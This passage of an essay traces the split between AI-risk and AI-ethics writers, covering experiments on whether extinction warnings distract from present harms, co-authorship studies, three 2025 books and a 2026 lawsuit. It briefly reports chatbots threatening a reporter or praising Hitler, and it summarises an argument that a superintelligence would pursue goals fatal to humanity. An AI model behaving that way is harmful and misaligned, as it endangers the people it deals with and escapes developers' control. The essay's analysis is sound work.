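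O'Neil, Eubanks and Noble remained the writers usually associated with harm done by scores and searches. The *Boston Review* article that called their ideas "a new common sense" appeared a year later, but it was about predictive algorithms. Gebru and Bender became the writers usually associated with harm done by chatbots. Bostrom didn't need a successor because he had written about any sufficiently capable machine, whatever its design.

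His vivid examples probably helped too. In an interview for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a specialist from the arts and humanities said that Tegmark and Bostrom had "wonderful stories" that made superintelligence very easy to talk about, but warned that this did not make it the greatest risk.

Some people thought the language of rivalry was misleading. In a post that OODA Loop excerpted, Bender objected to journalists asking her about a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics. She called the word ahistorical because it implies that the two were once a single community. The separate acknowledgements, friendships and foundations behind the earlier books support her point. In 2024, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas argued in *Views on AI Aren't Binary* that opinions about AI are too varied to fit two camps, but that the stereotype still affects whether researchers trust one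 another. They recommended that people say publicly when they agree with the other side.

Others feared that companies would benefit from the quarrel. Carnegie Council's *Silicon Valley is knowingly violating ethical AI principles* (2023) warned that natural allies were "at each other's throats", which made it easier for vested interests to ignore them all. A month later an editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, repeated Crawford's complaint from 2016. It told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

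### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Crawford's claim that distant dangers draw attention away from present ones went almost untested for eight years. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) then tested it on members of the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments between February and June 2024, they divided 10,800 people in the United States and Britain into four groups. The first read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. The second read about its present harms, the third read about its benefits, and the fourth read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in content but not in tone.

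Everyone then rated the dangers. The main results compare people who read about extinction with people who read nothing:

| What people rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
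| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction, but did not consistently make them less worried about anything else. Only the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment supports Crawford, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. At the usual 5% threshold, that many tests would be expected to produce three or four false positives by chance, so they applied a correction, and the fall then just missed significance. People in every group of the third experiment also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

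This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim. But the participants had only just read the headlines, and five headlines are very little exposure compared with years of news. Rating scales also let people say they are very worried about everything, whereas a foundation with one grant to give or a parliamentary committee with one free afternoon has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the dangers, which would force such a choice, but their main results are based on the ratings.

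*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, makes the same distinction. It counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan credits Bostrom's book with turning "fringe internet philosophy into mainstream discourse", and thinks government officials have since put most of their energy into speculative systems. He writes that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned discrimination and labour but placed its strongest duties on developers of very large models. Britain set up a taskforce for extreme risks.

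O'Sullivan has a point about the order, since the same administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which covers the ethics books' subjects, was not binding. But the order doesn't show that officials would have done more about hiring tests if they had never heard of superintelligence. Ford and MacArthur also kept funding AI ethics while Open Philanthropy funded AI risk, so there is no sign that one cause took these donors' money from the other.

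Cause and effect are hard to separate here. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) discuss the argument that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment and so distracts from present harms. They suggest that ChatGPT explains the timing more simply, because it both attracted investors and alarmed people about where the technology was going. They add that even if the talk did increase investment, there would still need to be evidence that the investment distracted anyone.

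### Who writes with whom

Researchers have measured the distance between the two communities more precisely than its effects. Roytburg and Miller analyzed 6,442 papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one camp. They also looked for the shortest chain of co-authors linking each safety researcher to each ethics researcher. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of these chains, and the top 1% lay on 58%. The summary of their article attributes the links to 5% of papers, but the results are for authors.

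In those numbers, a few dozen people seem to connect the two fields, but this is almost entirely because some professors have many co-authors, as in any science. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random among the same authors, the top 5% still lay on 86.4% of the chains. Another of their measurements is better evidence of a separation, though a moderate one. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs from opposite camps could reach each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

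Their data begin only after all five books were out, and they also describe authors rather than readers. Co-authorship doesn't show who has read O'Neil's books or whether people who write together agree about superintelligence.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what the papers contain. Besides disengagement, by far the commonest form, they distinguish three ways in which one field can deal with the other:

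| Form of engagement | What the writers do | AI ethics papers | AI safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other field | 26 | 6 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Mention the other field's concerns alongside their own without working through the differences | 24 | 48 |
| Critical bridging | Face the disagreements and look for problems to solve together | 21 | 38 |

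Confrontation came mostly from AI ethics. One of these papers, for example, argues that fears of losing control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. Safety researchers were more likely to mention ethics politely and move on. The difference may arise because a field that believes it is losing money and attention has more reason to attack. Public hostility is probably more common on social media, which the study did not cover.

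The classification is also less certain than it looks in the table. The researchers checked the language model's scores for 272 papers by hand. Their agreement with the model was weak at first and became substantial only after they read its reasons and revised their judgements where they found those reasons convincing, so the later agreement is not a fully independent check.

They also found that the fields meet over moral reasoning as a way to guide AI, which about a third of the bridging and confrontational papers deal with, compared with a tenth of the disengaged ones. Safety researchers want to give machines human values, which raises the ethicists' question of whose values those are. The two groups almost never met over technical work on making systems robust. Papers that engaged with the other field often discussed discrimination, but usually as an example of harm, and they offered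 few new methods for reducing it.

### The books of 2025

Three prominent books of 2025 show how far the older pattern had lasted among publishers.

| Book | Authors | Publisher and month | Main danger | What the authors want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Empire of AI* | Karen Hao, a journalist | Penguin Press, May | Companies that take labour, data and natural resources from people with little power | Smaller systems and public control of the companies |
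| *The AI Con* | Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist | Harper, May | Hype that companies use to justify surveillance, worse jobs and worse services | Refusal, ridicule and regulation |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI | Little, Brown, September | A superintelligence that kills everyone | A worldwide halt to large-scale work on general AI |

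Yudkowsky and Soares kept Bostrom's argument but wrote for the general public. Bostrom had hedged and addressed a few investigators, whereas they say that catastrophe is close to certain on the present course and want governments to stop it. They compare fighting a superintelligence to playing chess against Stockfish, a program that no human can beat. People can predict that Stockfish will win even though they can't predict its winning moves.

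Yudkowsky and Soares also had real examples of AI misbehavior, which Bostrom had lacked. A modern model's behavior depends on billions of numbers learned during training, so engineers cannot simply find and correct the lines of code responsible when a model threatens a reporter or praises Hitler. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that nobody can choose a superintelligence's goals either. The examples show that developers lack full control over their models' behavior, but they don't establish that a much more capable system would have goals that lead to human extinction, and several reviewers rejected that inference.

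The book reached the *New York Times* list for hardback nonfiction, as Tegmark's had. Tegmark and Tim Urban, the blogger who had popularised Bostrom, endorsed it, as did Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, and the actor Stephen Fry. Reviewers were badly split. *The Guardian* made it a book of the day, while Gary Marcus, who had argued with Barrat twelve years earlier, called it "deeply flawed" in *The Times Literary Supplement*. Clara Collier, writing in *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism, was also unconvinced. Best-selling writers on AI risk could therefore no longer count on the approval of their own community, which was now large enough for its members to disagree in public.

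Hao's book comes from a different tradition. Like Eubanks, she travelled to meet the people affected, including Kenyan workers who had read disturbing text so that OpenAI's models could learn to avoid it, and Chileans who opposed data centres. She also reported from inside OpenAI, which the three earlier ethics authors could not have done because the company hardly figured in their subject. She treats the fear of superintelligence as part of her story, in which people who feared the technology and people who longed for it both found reasons to build it first. Musk and Altman's decision to found OpenAI after reading Bostrom fits that account fairly well.

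Bender and Hanna go further and reject both enthusiasm and alarm as hype. Hanna works at the institute that Gebru founded, which ties the book closely to the 2023 reply. Their complaints about surveillance and bad jobs don't depend on how capable AI is. Their view that companies mainly exaggerate what the software can do has become much harder to hold since Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software for checking mathematics, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Bender and Hanna's view also leaves them little to say to a reader who has lost work to a program that does the job well.

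Stephen Marche reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and *The AI Con* together in *The New York Times*, under a headline about whether bots or people would end humanity first. He compared the first book to a Scientology manual. In *New Scientist*, Jacob Aron called the extinction argument fatally flawed and wanted people to focus on problems such as climate change. In the press, the two warnings still competed for readers' attention, although both sets of authors now wrote about the same companies and often the same chatbots.

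The religious comparison has also lasted since Lanier made it in 2014. In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) compares warnings about superintelligence to Jewish and Christian prophecies. Both start with a flawed world and pass through tribulation to a paradise that not everyone may enter. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of old anxieties. This doesn't follow, because a prediction can resemble a prophecy and still be true, and Thelot offers no separate reason to think engineers could control a superintelligence.

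Thelot mentions predictive policing that worsens cycles of imprisonment and hiring software that excludes disabled applicants as examples of what the fear of apocalypse hides. These are O'Neil's subjects, but Thelot's footnotes cite Bostrom twice and never cite O'Neil. By 2026 a writer could treat such examples as common knowledge. People still associated Bostrom's ideas with him, but O'Neil's had spread so widely that many people who repeated them may not have known where they had first read them, which may not have been in her book.

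### Coalitions and a lawsuit

Since 2023 some organisations have tried to campaign on both concerns. In October of that year, seven months after the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice used a joint letter to call for three American policies against "both present harms and emerging threats". Encode Justice was a youth group that had begun in 2020 by opposing a California plan to replace cash bail with risk scores, so its members already knew the kind of problem the ethics books described. In March 2026 the institute published a Pro-Human AI Declaration, warning of AI that replaces people and concentrates power in "unaccountable institutions", a phrase that would fit in Noble's book.

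These texts show that Tegmark's institute had changed how it addressed the public, perhaps partly because of the criticism in 2023. They are weaker evidence of a merger, since an organisation can borrow another movement's language without changing its priorities. The institute's largest recent campaign, a statement from the autumn of 2025 with 134,015 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The demand for public support would have pleased Gebru and Bender, but the statement is about a future machine.

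Researchers also have a shared meeting place in the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which holds a yearly conference. Bo and colleagues recruited most of their 93 survey participants through its 2026 meeting. They grouped participants by whether their main work was technical, sociotechnical, or concerned with governance or moral questions, rather than by safety and ethics. Technical researchers collaborated less across disciplines and placed less value on studies of human subjects. Some of the apparent disagreement about the future may therefore come from the ordinary difficulty that engineers and social scientists have with each other's methods. But people who attend a joint conference are probably friendlier to the other side than those who stay away.

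One lawsuit combines the two approaches more fully than any of these. On 12 November 2026, nonprofits including the consumer group Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The plaintiffs want a court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices. As evidence, they cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

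They describe the same danger Bostrom did, but they are pursuing it as Behm's father pursued Kroger, with named companies and an existing statute. Altman had been publishing such warnings since 2015, when he recommended *Superintelligence* to his readers. Gebru and Bender had dismissed this kind of talk as hype that served the companies. A consumer lawyer can use it against them, because a company that tells the public its product may be catastrophic will find it awkward to argue in court that the fear is absurd.

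The case may still fail because California generally lets private plaintiffs use its unfair competition law only if they have already lost money or property. Behm could point to a job he did not get, but extinction is a possible future harm, so the nonprofits will probably need to prove some present injury before a judge considers it.
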